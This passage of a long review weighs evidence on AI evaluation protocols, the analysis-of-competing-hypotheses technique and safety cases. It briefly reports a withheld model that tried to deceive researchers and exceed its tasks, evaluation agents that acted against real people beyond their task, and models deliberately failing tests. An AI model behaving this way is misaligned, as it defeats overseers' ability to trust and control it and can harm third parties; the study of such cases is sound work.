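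The most ambitious claim is that protocols give outsiders leverage. An evaluator with only a general sense that a model is dangerous is easy to ignore, but one with a protocol can point to a written requirement that the developer has not met, which may give an official grounds to act. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes that developers test their models for catastrophic risks, show how they have reduced those risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency with the authority to act on them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) adds a follow-up stage in which a company would document and justify its response to a finding, and the verification organization would retest the system, partly to check that the fix had not caused related problems. A safety case offers similar leverage because a reviewer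 can reject a particular step in it. Practitioners in older industries tend to think well of safety cases.

Leverage is of little use unless someone independent has it, but developers do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

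Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK government's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on companies' goodwill. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of such powers among the gaps in regulation, along with the lack of independent verification of safety claims and of a "power to stop". Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators working inside companies may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

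*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, another forum post, objects more fundamentally that evaluations move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If a company normally releases a model unless testers find something alarming, the testers have to prove their case in whatever time the company allows. This objection is stronger against red teaming, where a clean result can serve as permission to release, than against safety cases of the kind Buhl and colleagues describe, where the burden stays with the developer. Whether a protocol strengthens outsiders or the company may depend on what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

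### Do evaluations change decisions?

If protocols give outsiders leverage, companies should change something when outsiders report a danger. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues, examines whether they do. The team collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about advanced models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might amount to a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Of the findings they assessed for significant risk, 179 met their criteria.

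For 154 of those 179 findings (86%), the team found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the company had to attribute it explicitly. The team found documented policy uptake for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

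This test is strict because a company that quietly fixed a fault would fail it. The true rate of response could therefore be 14% or higher. If companies had quietly fixed half of the other 154 faults, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%. But a documented response does not prove that the evaluation caused it, since the company may already have known about the fault. The figures therefore don't show how often evaluations lead to changes in models. They are stronger evidence against the argument from accountability, because outsiders cannot check whether a quiet repair happened or worked.

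OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that a test can stop a release. In late September 2026 the company confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Gangwar, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, writes that the model tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and to go beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release it, because people had expected it to improve greatly on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help.

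But OpenAI was acting on its own tests, so the case does not show that outsiders have leverage. The decision also did not depend on the playbook, the shared guidance OpenAI had published four months earlier. The playbook leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and that kind of problem led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. As with any model a company withholds, nobody can check whether the decision was right.

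One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that tests can change a decision when the developer runs them and has a standard it's prepared to enforce. Public evidence that outsiders' findings have the same effect is much weaker. The Belfer Center team concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transportation, could make companies respond more consistently. If governments introduce such procedures, researchers could repeat the count to see whether the 86% falls.

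### The unplanned experiment

People can improve a protocol while using it only if they can tell whether a change made it better. Graydon and Holloway, both then at NASA's Langley Research Center, raised this problem in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* about software for aircraft, cars and other systems whose failure can kill people.

Graydon and Holloway argue that accepting software because it meets a standard, without knowing whether the standard works, is an experiment. Developers build the software and find out later whether it was safe. Unless someone plans what data to collect, the experiment is unlikely to support a definite conclusion about the standard. Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that each AI safety evaluation is itself an experiment and must be interpreted as carefully as one. Graydon and Holloway are concerned with the larger experiment of relying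 on such procedures at all.

Graydon and Holloway are not convinced that aviation software's excellent safety record proves that standards work, although supporters of standards often cite such records as proof. Developers' care could explain the record, since careful developers may both follow standards and write safe software. Several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build acceptably safe software without their standards.

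Before researchers can collect the right data, they need to know what it means for a standard to work. Graydon and Holloway found no widely agreed definition and sorted the candidate definitions into four groups. They were writing about conventional software, so applying their definitions to AI is an inference.

Under one definition, a standard works if it limits uncertainty about a claim, such as the claim that a program will not cause an accident. Each requirement filters out some faults, and certifiers judge whether the remaining faults pose an unacceptable risk. Graydon and Holloway consider this the most relevant definition for decisions about using software, but think nobody yet knows enough to say whether any standard meets it. An AI evaluation protocol would meet it by making a release board's estimates of risk more accurate, which is very close to outcome validation.

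A more modest definition is that developers make fewer mistakes of particular kinds, or catch more of them. The list of mistakes might come from past accidents. The AI Security Institute revised its procedures in this way after AI agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, beyond the task it had set them. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work. These changes were clearly sensible even without a controlled trial, but they address a problem that had already occurred, and a new kind of system may fail in a new way.

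A standard might also work by making developers more competent. It can teach good practice to people who read it, or keep out organizations that lack the necessary skill. The International Network's document could teach new evaluators something even if nobody checked whether they followed it.

Under the remaining definition, a standard works if it gives certifiers leverage to improve safety, because an assessor who can refuse a certificate can insist on a safer design. Developers may also work more carefully when they know that an outsider will check. On this view, the requirements can be ambiguous and need not filter out unsafe systems by themselves. But Graydon and Holloway add that the assessor must be able to tell whether a system is acceptably safe, or whether an alternative would be safer. An assessor who takes the hospital red team's 3% for a small risk will approve the model, even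 with the legal power to stop it.

Graydon and Holloway want standards committees to define what "works" means for each standard. A company that adopts an AI protocol now could do the same, and Anthropic did something similar with a red-team method. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method for finding ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to match or beat the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal met in October. Anthropic judged its own result, and it measured how well the method found faults, not whether anyone made better decisions. Even so, it had defined success beforehand, and it tested the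 method against a real alternative while the safeguards were in use.

Learning from many companies would require them to share data. Graydon and Holloway expect companies to be reluctant, because competitors might copy their methods or someone might sue. They suggest a trusted broker that would combine the data and remove identifying details. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes something similar for AI, with anonymous summaries of the measurement tools evaluators used, recurring failures and trends in the evaluators' own performance. Lawmakers or companies might still refuse to revise a protocol, but without data they would have little reason to revise it.

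The summaries would be more useful if they also included the probability decision-makers assigned to each risk before release. The hospital board could write down its 5% estimate in a minute and check it a month later, without delaying the release.

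## What experiments on structured analytic techniques found

Psychologists have tested structured analytic techniques by asking people for probabilities and comparing their answers with the truth. Some experimenters set problems whose correct answers they could calculate, so that they didn't have to wait for events. They could compare people who used a technique with people who did not. Most of the direct tests concern analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which changed how people worked but did not make their judgments more accurate.

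### How ACH ranks hypotheses

An analyst using the standard version of ACH follows eight steps:

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally so that exactly one of them must be true.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate each pairing from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral) to −2 (highly inconsistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to separate the hypotheses.
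5. Add up the negative ratings for each hypothesis.
6. Check whether the result depends on a few critical items.
7. Report the conclusion.
8. List future events that would support or undermine it.

In the fifth step, the unusual one, the analyst ignores positive ratings and ranks the hypothesis with the least evidence against it first. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a new building is a weapons plant or a fertiliser plant, and fills in this invented table.

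| Evidence | Weapons plant | Fertiliser plant |
|---|---|---|
| Armed guards at the gate | 2 | 0 |
| Three rings of fencing | 2 | 0 |
| Deliveries of industrial chemicals | 2 | 1 |
| Staff forbidden to discuss their work | 2 | 0 |
| No ventilation stacks on the roof | −2 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

The analyst should conclude that the building is probably a fertiliser plant, because −1 is closer to zero than −2. The four items that strongly suggest a weapons plant do not affect this conclusion.

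Heuer wanted analysts to stop collecting support for a favourite theory. His rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan disproves "all swans are white", while no number of white swans can prove it. But Popper was discussing universal claims, whereas intelligence questions are usually about a particular case, and a single contrary fact seldom settles them.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, uses the evidence for and against each hypothesis by comparing how likely all the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. To apply it to the table, suppose a rating of 2 means that the item would turn up 90% of the time under that hypothesis, 1 means 70%, 0 means 50%, −1 means 30% and −2 means 10%. Assume also that the items are independent once we know what the building is. The chance of seeing all five items is then 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.0656,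 for a weapons plant, and 0.5³ × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.0263, for a fertiliser plant. If the two were equally likely to begin with, the probability of a weapons plant is 0.0656 ÷ (0.0656 + 0.0263), or 71%.

Heuer's rule gives the right ranking when the contrary evidence is close to conclusive. If only 1% of weapons plants lacked ventilation stacks, the probability of a weapons plant would fall to 20%. But an analyst might reasonably give −2 in either case, and so can't tell from the table whether the rule is safe to use.

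ACH also has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility is before considering the evidence. If 19 out of 20 new plants in the country made fertiliser, the 71% would drop to about 12%. The fertiliser plant would again be the better answer, but because of the base rate, which is not in the table.

The coarse scale can also lead analysts who agree about all the evidence to different conclusions. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A, and that three other items count somewhat more strongly against hypothesis B. They all give A a total of −5, but they differ in how readily they use −2. The first gives −2 to all three items against B, for a total of −6, and favours A. The second gives −2 to two of the items and −1 to the other, which produces a tie. The third gives −1 to all three, for a total of −3, and favours B.

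### Fifty analysts and four tribes

Despite these reasons for doubt, a crude method can still help people who would otherwise do worse. Mandel, Mandeep Dhami and their colleagues tested whether ACH helps, using 50 analysts in training at a UK intelligence organisation. They randomly assigned half to take their scheduled half-day ACH course before using the method on a problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

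The analysts read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were told how common each of 12 characteristics, such as having a job or speaking a certain language, was in each tribe. They then read about a captured man who had six of these characteristics and lacked the other six. They estimated the probability that he belonged to each tribe. By Bayes' theorem, assuming that the characteristics were independent within each tribe, the correct answers were 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

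Base rates mattered in this problem because the evidence alone fitted the smallest tribe and the 30% tribe about equally well. Dividing each correct answer by the tribe's share of the population shows this. An analyst who ignored population shares therefore had little reason to choose one over the other.

The researchers measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between an analyst's four probabilities and the four correct ones. The ACH group's mean error was 0.26 and the other group's was 0.21. The standardised difference, *d*, was 0.43, usually considered small to medium. A randomly chosen analyst from the ACH group would have about a 62% chance of being less accurate than a randomly chosen analyst from the other group.

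A gap this large could easily be due to chance. With only 25 people in each group, the *p*-value was .14, meaning a gap at least as large would appear about 14% of the time if ACH had no effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from an improvement of 0.02 to a worsening of 0.11. So the experiment does not show that ACH does harm, but it is fairly good evidence against a large benefit on this kind of problem.

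Both groups did badly. Someone who ignored all the material and answered 25% for every tribe would have had a smaller error (0.135), as would someone who copied out the population shares (0.095). The analysts had learned something from the material, since answers generated at random had an error of 0.33.

ACH did help people judge how useful the evidence was. The researchers asked participants how useful each characteristic was for identifying the man's tribe, and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the other group. But people who rated the evidence better were hardly more accurate in the ACH group (the correlation between rating quality and error was −0.10), while in the other group they were clearly more accurate (−0.42).

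The researchers had not predicted this last result and wanted it replicated. They suggest that working along the rows makes people think carefully about each piece of evidence, but the adding-up rule then makes poor use of what they have learned. If so, a test that ended with the usefulness ratings would have made ACH look successful. The hospital board made a similar mistake with its 3%, though this comparison is an inference, since the analysts were not judging AI systems.

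### What the analysts did with the method

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) coded and compared the written reasoning of the same 50 people. All 25 people in the ACH group drew the table, but only five followed the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. Nineteen added up the evidence on both sides, which is closer to what Bayes' theorem requires.

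The training may have drawn attention away from base rates. Three of the 25 ACH users took them into account, compared with 13 of the 25 people in the other group. The two groups did about equally well on the simplest measure, with 36% of the ACH group and 33% of the other group picking the correct tribe.

These written records are also evidence about whether structured techniques make reasoning visible, as their defenders say. ACH users were more likely to identify all 12 pieces of evidence (92% against 68%), and 15 of them checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one person in the other group. But the ACH users' final conclusions matched their own revised tables in only 16 of 25 cases. Dhami and colleagues could make the same comparison for 16 people in the other group, and all 16 reached the conclusion that their working supported. A reviewer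 who relied on the ACH tables would therefore have misunderstood how roughly a third of those analysts reached their answers.

Better training than the half day these analysts received might have helped, and a fair trial of the full method would need people who followed it. But agencies also have to work with analysts as they are. In research that Dhami and colleagues cite, army intelligence officers resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions. The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook uses a modified version, in which analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores. Two offices that both say they use ACH can therefore follow different rules and rank the same hypotheses differently.

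### Correcting the answers afterwards

The 50 analysts' biggest mistake was giving probabilities that were too high in total, which was easy to fix. Exactly one of the four tribes had to be correct, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The average total was 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. People often make this mistake when they judge several possibilities separately, because each seems fairly plausible on its own.

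Mandel and his colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers as little as possible to make them total 100%. If an analyst answers 40%, 40%, 50% and 40%, the total is 170%, and subtracting 17.5 percentage points from each answer gives 22.5%, 22.5%, 32.5% and 22.5%. This reduces the mean absolute error from 0.175 to 0.11 without anyone re-examining the evidence.

Across all 50 analysts, this correction cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. It also shrank the gap between the groups to 0.01. The ACH group's apparent disadvantage had come mostly from its analysts assigning probabilities that added up to too much.

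The researchers then averaged the corrected answers of all 50 people, which reduced the error to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the benefit from averaging came with the first three analysts, so an agency could get much of it by asking three people for separate numerical judgments.

The 61% figure should be interpreted cautiously, as the researchers warned, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. The corrected average of random answers settles near 25% for each tribe, which happens to be fairly close to the truth in this problem. The average of all 50 analysts was only about as accurate as the population shares alone. The better evidence for averaging is that larger groups of analysts ranked the tribes more accurately, which did not happen with random answers.

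ACH may even make averaging less useful. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) describes an experiment the two ran with Irwin, in which people playing analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their averaged answers were less accurate after ACH than before, and the difference grew as more people were included in the average. Participants also tended to treat two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent. This could explain the result, because averaging cancels mistakes that differ from person to person but not mistakes they share.

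### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer hoped ACH would improve accuracy, but he designed it mainly to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out or overweight evidence that supports an existing belief. Several experiments measured this bias directly.

One of the earliest used a real disaster. In 1989 an explosion in a gun turret killed sailors aboard the battleship USS *Iowa*, and investigators never conclusively established the cause. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, gave 24 employees of a research company three possible explanations and 60 pieces of evidence, in four rounds of 15. Half the participants used ACH. (The experiment appeared in a journal in 2008 with Paul Lehner as first author, and later papers usually cite that version.)

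After each round, the participants divided 100 points among the explanations. People who favoured an explanation tended to rate the next round of evidence as more supportive of it. The correlation was 0.28 in the ACH group and 0.36 in the other group, and the difference was not statistically significant. ACH users were also no more willing to abandon their first choice.

The result changed when the researchers separated participants by experience. Among people who had never worked as intelligence analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, which looks like a large improvement. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

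The improvement among novices is weak evidence because it comes from comparing seven people with five. The statistical test also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is. Cheikes and colleagues concluded that ACH was not a reliable remedy but thought variations on it deserved more study. They also noted that in an earlier experiment by Folker, ACH helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another.

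Martha Whitesmith later tested the version of ACH that the UK Cabinet Office taught to the country's intelligence agencies, using a scenario based on the intelligence about Iraq's weapons. According to Charles Twardy's notes on Hypothesis, a website for annotating documents, her participants were seven UK intelligence staff and 39 university staff and students. ACH had no statistically significant effect on confirmation bias or on whether the order of the information influenced people. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Whitesmith calculated that it had about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 23% chance of detecting a small one.

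A larger trial in a legal setting had a similar outcome. Maegherman and colleagues gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Students trained in ACH and students who had only read about cognitive bias preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and the two groups gave similar estimates of guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the table. Because the comparison group had also been warned about bias, the trial shows that ACH added little to a warning, but leaves open whether either helped more than doing neither.

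Karvetski and Mandel wanted to test people on evidence more like the kind analysts receive. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, worded as "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants rated with NATO's reliability codes. Participants had first said what probability each phrase and code meant to them, so the researchers could work out what each person should conclude from their own interpretation of the evidence.

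ACH users came no closer to those conclusions than people without a technique. They were also slightly less consistent. Each case had a mirror image that swapped the evidence for "gang member" and "street artist", so a consistent person would have swapped their probabilities too. On average, the probabilities were off by 0.22 with ACH and 0.18 without it, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = .051). ACH is supposed to make analysis more systematic, so even a lack of improvement is notable.

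The ACH tables contained another mistake. Participants judged some informants to be no better than a coin toss. Those informants' claims should have had no weight, but participants gave them about 30% of the weight of perfectly reliable evidence. Karvetski and Mandel did not collect such ratings from the group that didn't use ACH, so that group may have made the same mistake.

Even the layout of ACH's table may be a poor choice. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, gave 161 university staff and students the same evidence in one of three formats. They designed the problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose one answer and people who considered contrary evidence would choose the other. With ACH's layout, 62% chose the answer that suggested bias, compared with 67% with ordinary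 paragraphs and 39% with a transposed table, in which each hypothesis had its own row.

Reading along a row may make it easier to take in all the evidence about one hypothesis. The result needs to be replicated with more problems, and the layout did not change how people responded to the credibility of evidence. Still, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had tested the layout in the 25 years since Heuer published it, even though the experiment needed only paper, pencils and a £10 voucher for each volunteer.

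In a second study, the team gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Of these, 66% weighed evidence on both sides, 15% relied on contrary evidence alone, and 19% showed confirmation bias by relying on supporting evidence alone. But the participants received tables with the ratings already filled in, so the study did not test for bias in how people search for evidence or decide what it means.

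### How much the objections matter

The larger randomised trials came after Coulthart's 2017 review of 12 techniques, in which he wrote that ACH had a "highly credible evidence base". That conclusion is hard to maintain now. The research available to him was very thin, and Dhami and colleagues list the problems with the early studies. One involved nine three-person groups of students who all used ACH, so there was no comparison group. Others compared ACH with techniques that were not designed for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison groups already knew ACH.

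Small samples also weaken the case against the techniques, because failing to find an effect in 50 people is weak evidence that there is none. The two papers on the UK analysts describe a single experiment, so they should not count twice. Mandel also helped to run several of the most critical studies and had argued against the agencies' approach before some of them appeared. But Cheikes, Whitesmith and Maegherman led separate teams and found no general benefit either, and two of the experiments had about 200 participants each. The experiments could all have missed a small benefit, but probably not a large one.

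The UK analysts were beginners, with an average age of 28 and 14 months' experience. Supporters can also raise this as an objection, but beginners are the right people to test because agencies teach the techniques to new recruits. And in the *Iowa* experiment, the experienced analysts, half of whom had worked in the field for more than nine years, were the ones who showed no sign of benefiting.

The artificial problems are a more serious limitation. Real analysts don't receive exact percentages from a prisoner who has taken a truth serum, as the captured man in the tribe problem had. Mandel and his colleagues reply that ACH should work best on a neat problem, and that they see no reason why it would help with a messy one if it fails there. That reply is not quite convincing, because one purpose of ACH is to stop people from overlooking a hypothesis, and the tribe problem listed all four.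 Nobody has shown that ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed, but the tribe experiment could not have detected that benefit, since everyone in the group without ACH identified all four hypotheses.

Two other studies used the most realistic evidence. The *Iowa* problem had 60 pieces of often conflicting evidence, and the graffiti cases used vague language and doubtful informants. ACH produced no overall improvement in either study. Neither could measure accuracy, because nobody knew the true cause of the *Iowa* explosion and the graffiti cases had no correct answer, so they tested bias or consistency instead. The clearest test of accuracy used the least realistic problem.

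ACH made only a trivial difference when the researchers scored just the UK analysts' rankings of the hypotheses. The average correlation between an analyst's order and the correct order was 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it. Scoring the rankings is a fairer test because ACH produces a ranking, and its inventor never claimed that the totals were probabilities. An analyst might use it to identify the most likely tribe and still give numbers that add up to 177%. ACH users were also much more likely to leave hypotheses tied, which is of little use to someone who has to act on the most likely explanation. Of the 25 ACH users, 20 did so, compared with three of the 16 others whose rankings the researchers could score.

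Twardy suggests that ACH may show no benefit among intelligence analysts because Heuer's work has already reduced confirmation bias in the profession, including in the comparison groups. If so, the experiments understate what Heuer achieved. This would still be a weak argument for using the ACH table, since analysts would have learned the lesson without filling one in. It also can't explain the poor results for law students and members of the public.

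There is still little evidence on whether ACH helps colleagues who work together, and a good trial of teams could change the verdict.

### Techniques with better results

Structured techniques other than ACH may still improve reasoning. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared people working without a technique, people following a fixed sequence of steps, and people using a more flexible method called TRACE, who reasoned best. Unlike ACH, the fixed sequence had no table and counted supporting evidence, so the experiment did not test ACH. It also measured the quality of people's reasoning, which doesn't guarantee a correct answer. But it suggests that some of the trouble with structured techniques may come from making people perform steps in a set order whether or not the problem calls for them.

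A later review of research on brainstorming, devil's advocacy and ACH found support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy but none for ACH. Because five people will think of more ideas than one, researchers compare a brainstorming group of five with five people who work alone and then pool their ideas, with duplicates removed. The people working alone usually think of more. An agency that wants more hypotheses should therefore ask its analysts to write down their own ideas before the meeting. However, these studies mostly measure the number of ideas, and having more hypotheses helps only if the correct one is among them and the analysts recognise it.

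In devil's advocacy, one person argues against the conclusion that everyone else prefers. Charles Schwenk and Richard Cosier tested its effect on the accuracy of predictions in 1980. Later researchers studied groups in which each member knows something the others do not, so the best choice becomes clear only when they share it. A devil's advocate might help such groups by presenting the case that the majority would have left out. Devil's advocacy therefore has better support than ACH as a way to improve decisions. But that support comes from outside intelligence work, including research on business strategy, so agencies would still need to test the technique on their own analysts and questions.

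Short courses in probability also look promising. In an earlier study that Karvetski and Mandel describe, Mandel asked intelligence analysts to give probabilities for two possibilities and then choose between them. Only 53% consistently chose the one they had just rated more likely. After brief training with tree diagrams that break a population into groups, 83% did so.

Another team reduced confirmation bias with a video game that showed players their mistakes and let them practise avoiding them. Dhami and colleagues report that the effect of one session lasted at least two months.

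## Do safety cases improve safety decisions?

Engineers have used safety cases for much longer than intelligence analysts have used ACH, but researchers have tested safety cases far less. The nuclear industry began using them in the 1950s, and in Britain new defence, nuclear and rail systems now need one before going into service. AI developers and researchers often cite this long record as a reason to adopt them.

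### Building a case and finding its weak point

Most guidelines and standards tell a developer what evidence to produce. The author of a safety case must also explain why the evidence supports the claim, which Rushby, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases*, describe as the method's main novelty. ("Assurance case" is the wider term, which also covers arguments about properties such as security.)

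Suppose the company with the hospital problem also has a much smaller model, which it believes is too weak to help an attacker. Its safety case, again an invention, might look like this:

- Top claim: for the next six months, this model will give no meaningful help to a person with little technical training who wants to break into a hospital network.
  - Sub-claim 1: such a person would need help with at least one of three tasks, which are finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it, and moving from the first computer to the ones that matter.
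    - Evidence: a study of 40 past attacks.
  - Sub-claim 2: the model cannot do any of the three tasks.
    - Evidence: 90 test problems, 30 for each task, all of which the model failed.
  - Sub-claim 3: the tests drew out the best the model can do.
    - Evidence: a log showing that testers gave the model suitable tools and many attempts.

A reviewer should object to the step from the sub-claims to the top claim. The tests show that the model cannot do the tasks alone, but the top claim is about a person using the model. A beginner might write most of the code with help from online guides and ask the model only to explain an error message. Together they could finish a task that neither could finish alone. Testing the model on another 90 problems of the same kind would not answer this objection. The company would need to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a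 search engine, or make a narrower claim.

Safety engineers call a specific reason for doubt a "defeater". The reviewer's objection is a defeater for the reasoning, since the conclusion could be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate. Other defeaters concern the evidence, such as signs that the model recognised the tests and failed on purpose. Others contradict a claim directly, such as a report that a beginner used the model to break into a hospital.

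Missing reasoning is a problem in published AI work too. Researchers at the AI Security Institute wrote a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer therefore cannot see why the researchers thought the evidence was enough.

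The company could not use this kind of argument for its larger model, because the red team has already obtained working attacks from it.

### What older industries know

Britain turned to safety cases partly because detailed rules had worked poorly. In the 1970s a government committee concluded that prescribing particular precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking. Rules were also often out of date by the time they took effect or soon afterwards, as Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The same complaint would apply to detailed rules for AI, because AI changes faster than most industrial machinery.

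In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins looked for evidence that the method works and found almost none. Researchers had written a great deal about how to structure, review and automate safety cases, but hardly anyone had studied whether using one made a system safer. They warned that without such evidence the field "risks a crisis of legitimacy". All three worked at the University of York, where colleagues had done much of the early research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

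The main earlier attempt to answer this question was a 2017 study for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, who examined case studies and interviewed experts. They identified seven claims people make for the method, one about success in general and six about particular benefits. Winstead summarises their verdicts in *When Assurance Cases Are Needed For Security* (2025).

| Claim about assurance cases | Verdict |
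|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Well founded in history and expert consensus |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Easy to substantiate |
| They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice | Appears well backed |
| They organise information more effectively | True, but the rigour often makes them harder to follow |
| They meet modern certification challenges | Largely well supported, especially for complex or novel technology |
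| They are an efficient route to certification | Maybe, once an organisation has experience |
| They are a practical way to establish due diligence | Appears well founded |

These verdicts are mostly favourable, but they rest on interviews and on literature that, as Habli and colleagues note, contained very little systematic research. The first claim is also hard to disprove, because supporters can always say that a failed safety case was unsuitable for the job. None of the seven claims is that people who read a safety case judge risks more accurately. A company could use a safety case to establish due diligence, for example, without changing anyone's judgement of the risks.

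Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine practitioners for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* because little was known about how safety experts saw the benefits and difficulties of assurance cases. Interviews can show why people value a method and where it frustrates them. They are much weaker evidence of its effect on safety, because an engineer who writes a safety case for a braking system never sees what would have happened to the same system without one.

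In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) tried to turn the broad claims into testable hypotheses. According to Habli and colleagues, each hypothesis is that some type of argument gives some person more of a particular benefit than an alternative would. For the hospital board, a hypothesis about outcome validation might be that a safety case gives executives a more accurate estimate of risk than a plain report of the same test results.

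Habli and colleagues found this work useful but incomplete, because it offered many hypotheses that did not fit together and whose format left out the type of system and the setting. They want researchers to spell out each step by which a safety case is supposed to make a system safer, then compare that account with rival ones, including those unfavourable to safety cases.

They illustrate this with a possible study of aircraft software. Developers might write a structured safety case, keep a detailed log of hazards, or produce the documents that an aviation standard requires. They suggest that researchers first check whether the engineers now understood better how a software failure could endanger the aircraft, and then count the safety incidents the software caused over five years. They consider it plausible that a more rigorous argument would make very little difference for a conventional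 braking system but would reduce incidents for software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Nobody has run the study, but if it had that result, AI might be a good place to use safety cases, because so much about it is unfamiliar.

Writing a safety case takes money and time that a company could spend on other safety work, so comparing its benefits with those of that other work would be more informative than comparing it with doing nothing. Habli and colleagues doubt that senior managers would pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers could compare the results. They expect most of the practicable research to be case studies in real organisations.

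### A case study at CERN

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of roughly this kind. The researchers wrote an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's 27-kilometre particle accelerator, from its own beams. If a beam becomes unstable, the system must divert it into a large block of graphite within 400 millionths of a second.

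Four people built the case from public documents, using a method that requires writing down doubts about each claim and then trying to remove them. The finished case had 506 elements, including 105 doubts, and took 91.9 working days. That is little effort compared with the ten years it took to build the collider or the roughly $200 million cost of the protection system.

CERN's own experts then reviewed the result and confirmed ten doubts that the public documents did not cover in detail. The builders had listed seven of these as remaining risks, and the documents had not explored the other three. The experts also found six relevant doubts that the builders had missed or dismissed. The builders had therefore caught 102 of 108 doubts, or 94%.

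A doubt counted as missed only if the CERN reviewers noticed it, so a danger that nobody thought of would not have lowered that percentage. The ten doubts may also have been known already inside CERN, because the builders could check only the public documents. Three of the four builders worked for a company that specialises in assurance cases and had audited parts of the same system years earlier, so a newcomer might do worse.

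Viger and colleagues did not compare their method with any other, but they offer their results as a benchmark for future comparisons. The same four people might have raised the same ten doubts if they had spent 92 days on a conventional hazard analysis. Still, the study is good evidence that skilled people can write a large case with reasonable effort and raise relevant questions by doing so. It could not show whether answers to those questions would have improved the decision whether to switch the collider on, because CERN's engineers did not have to make that decision.

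### Putting a number on confidence

A board would find a safety case easier to use if it came with a number, such as 95% confidence in the top claim. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate one. Typically, an analyst rates the evidence at the bottom of the argument, and a formula combines the ratings step by step into a figure for the top claim.

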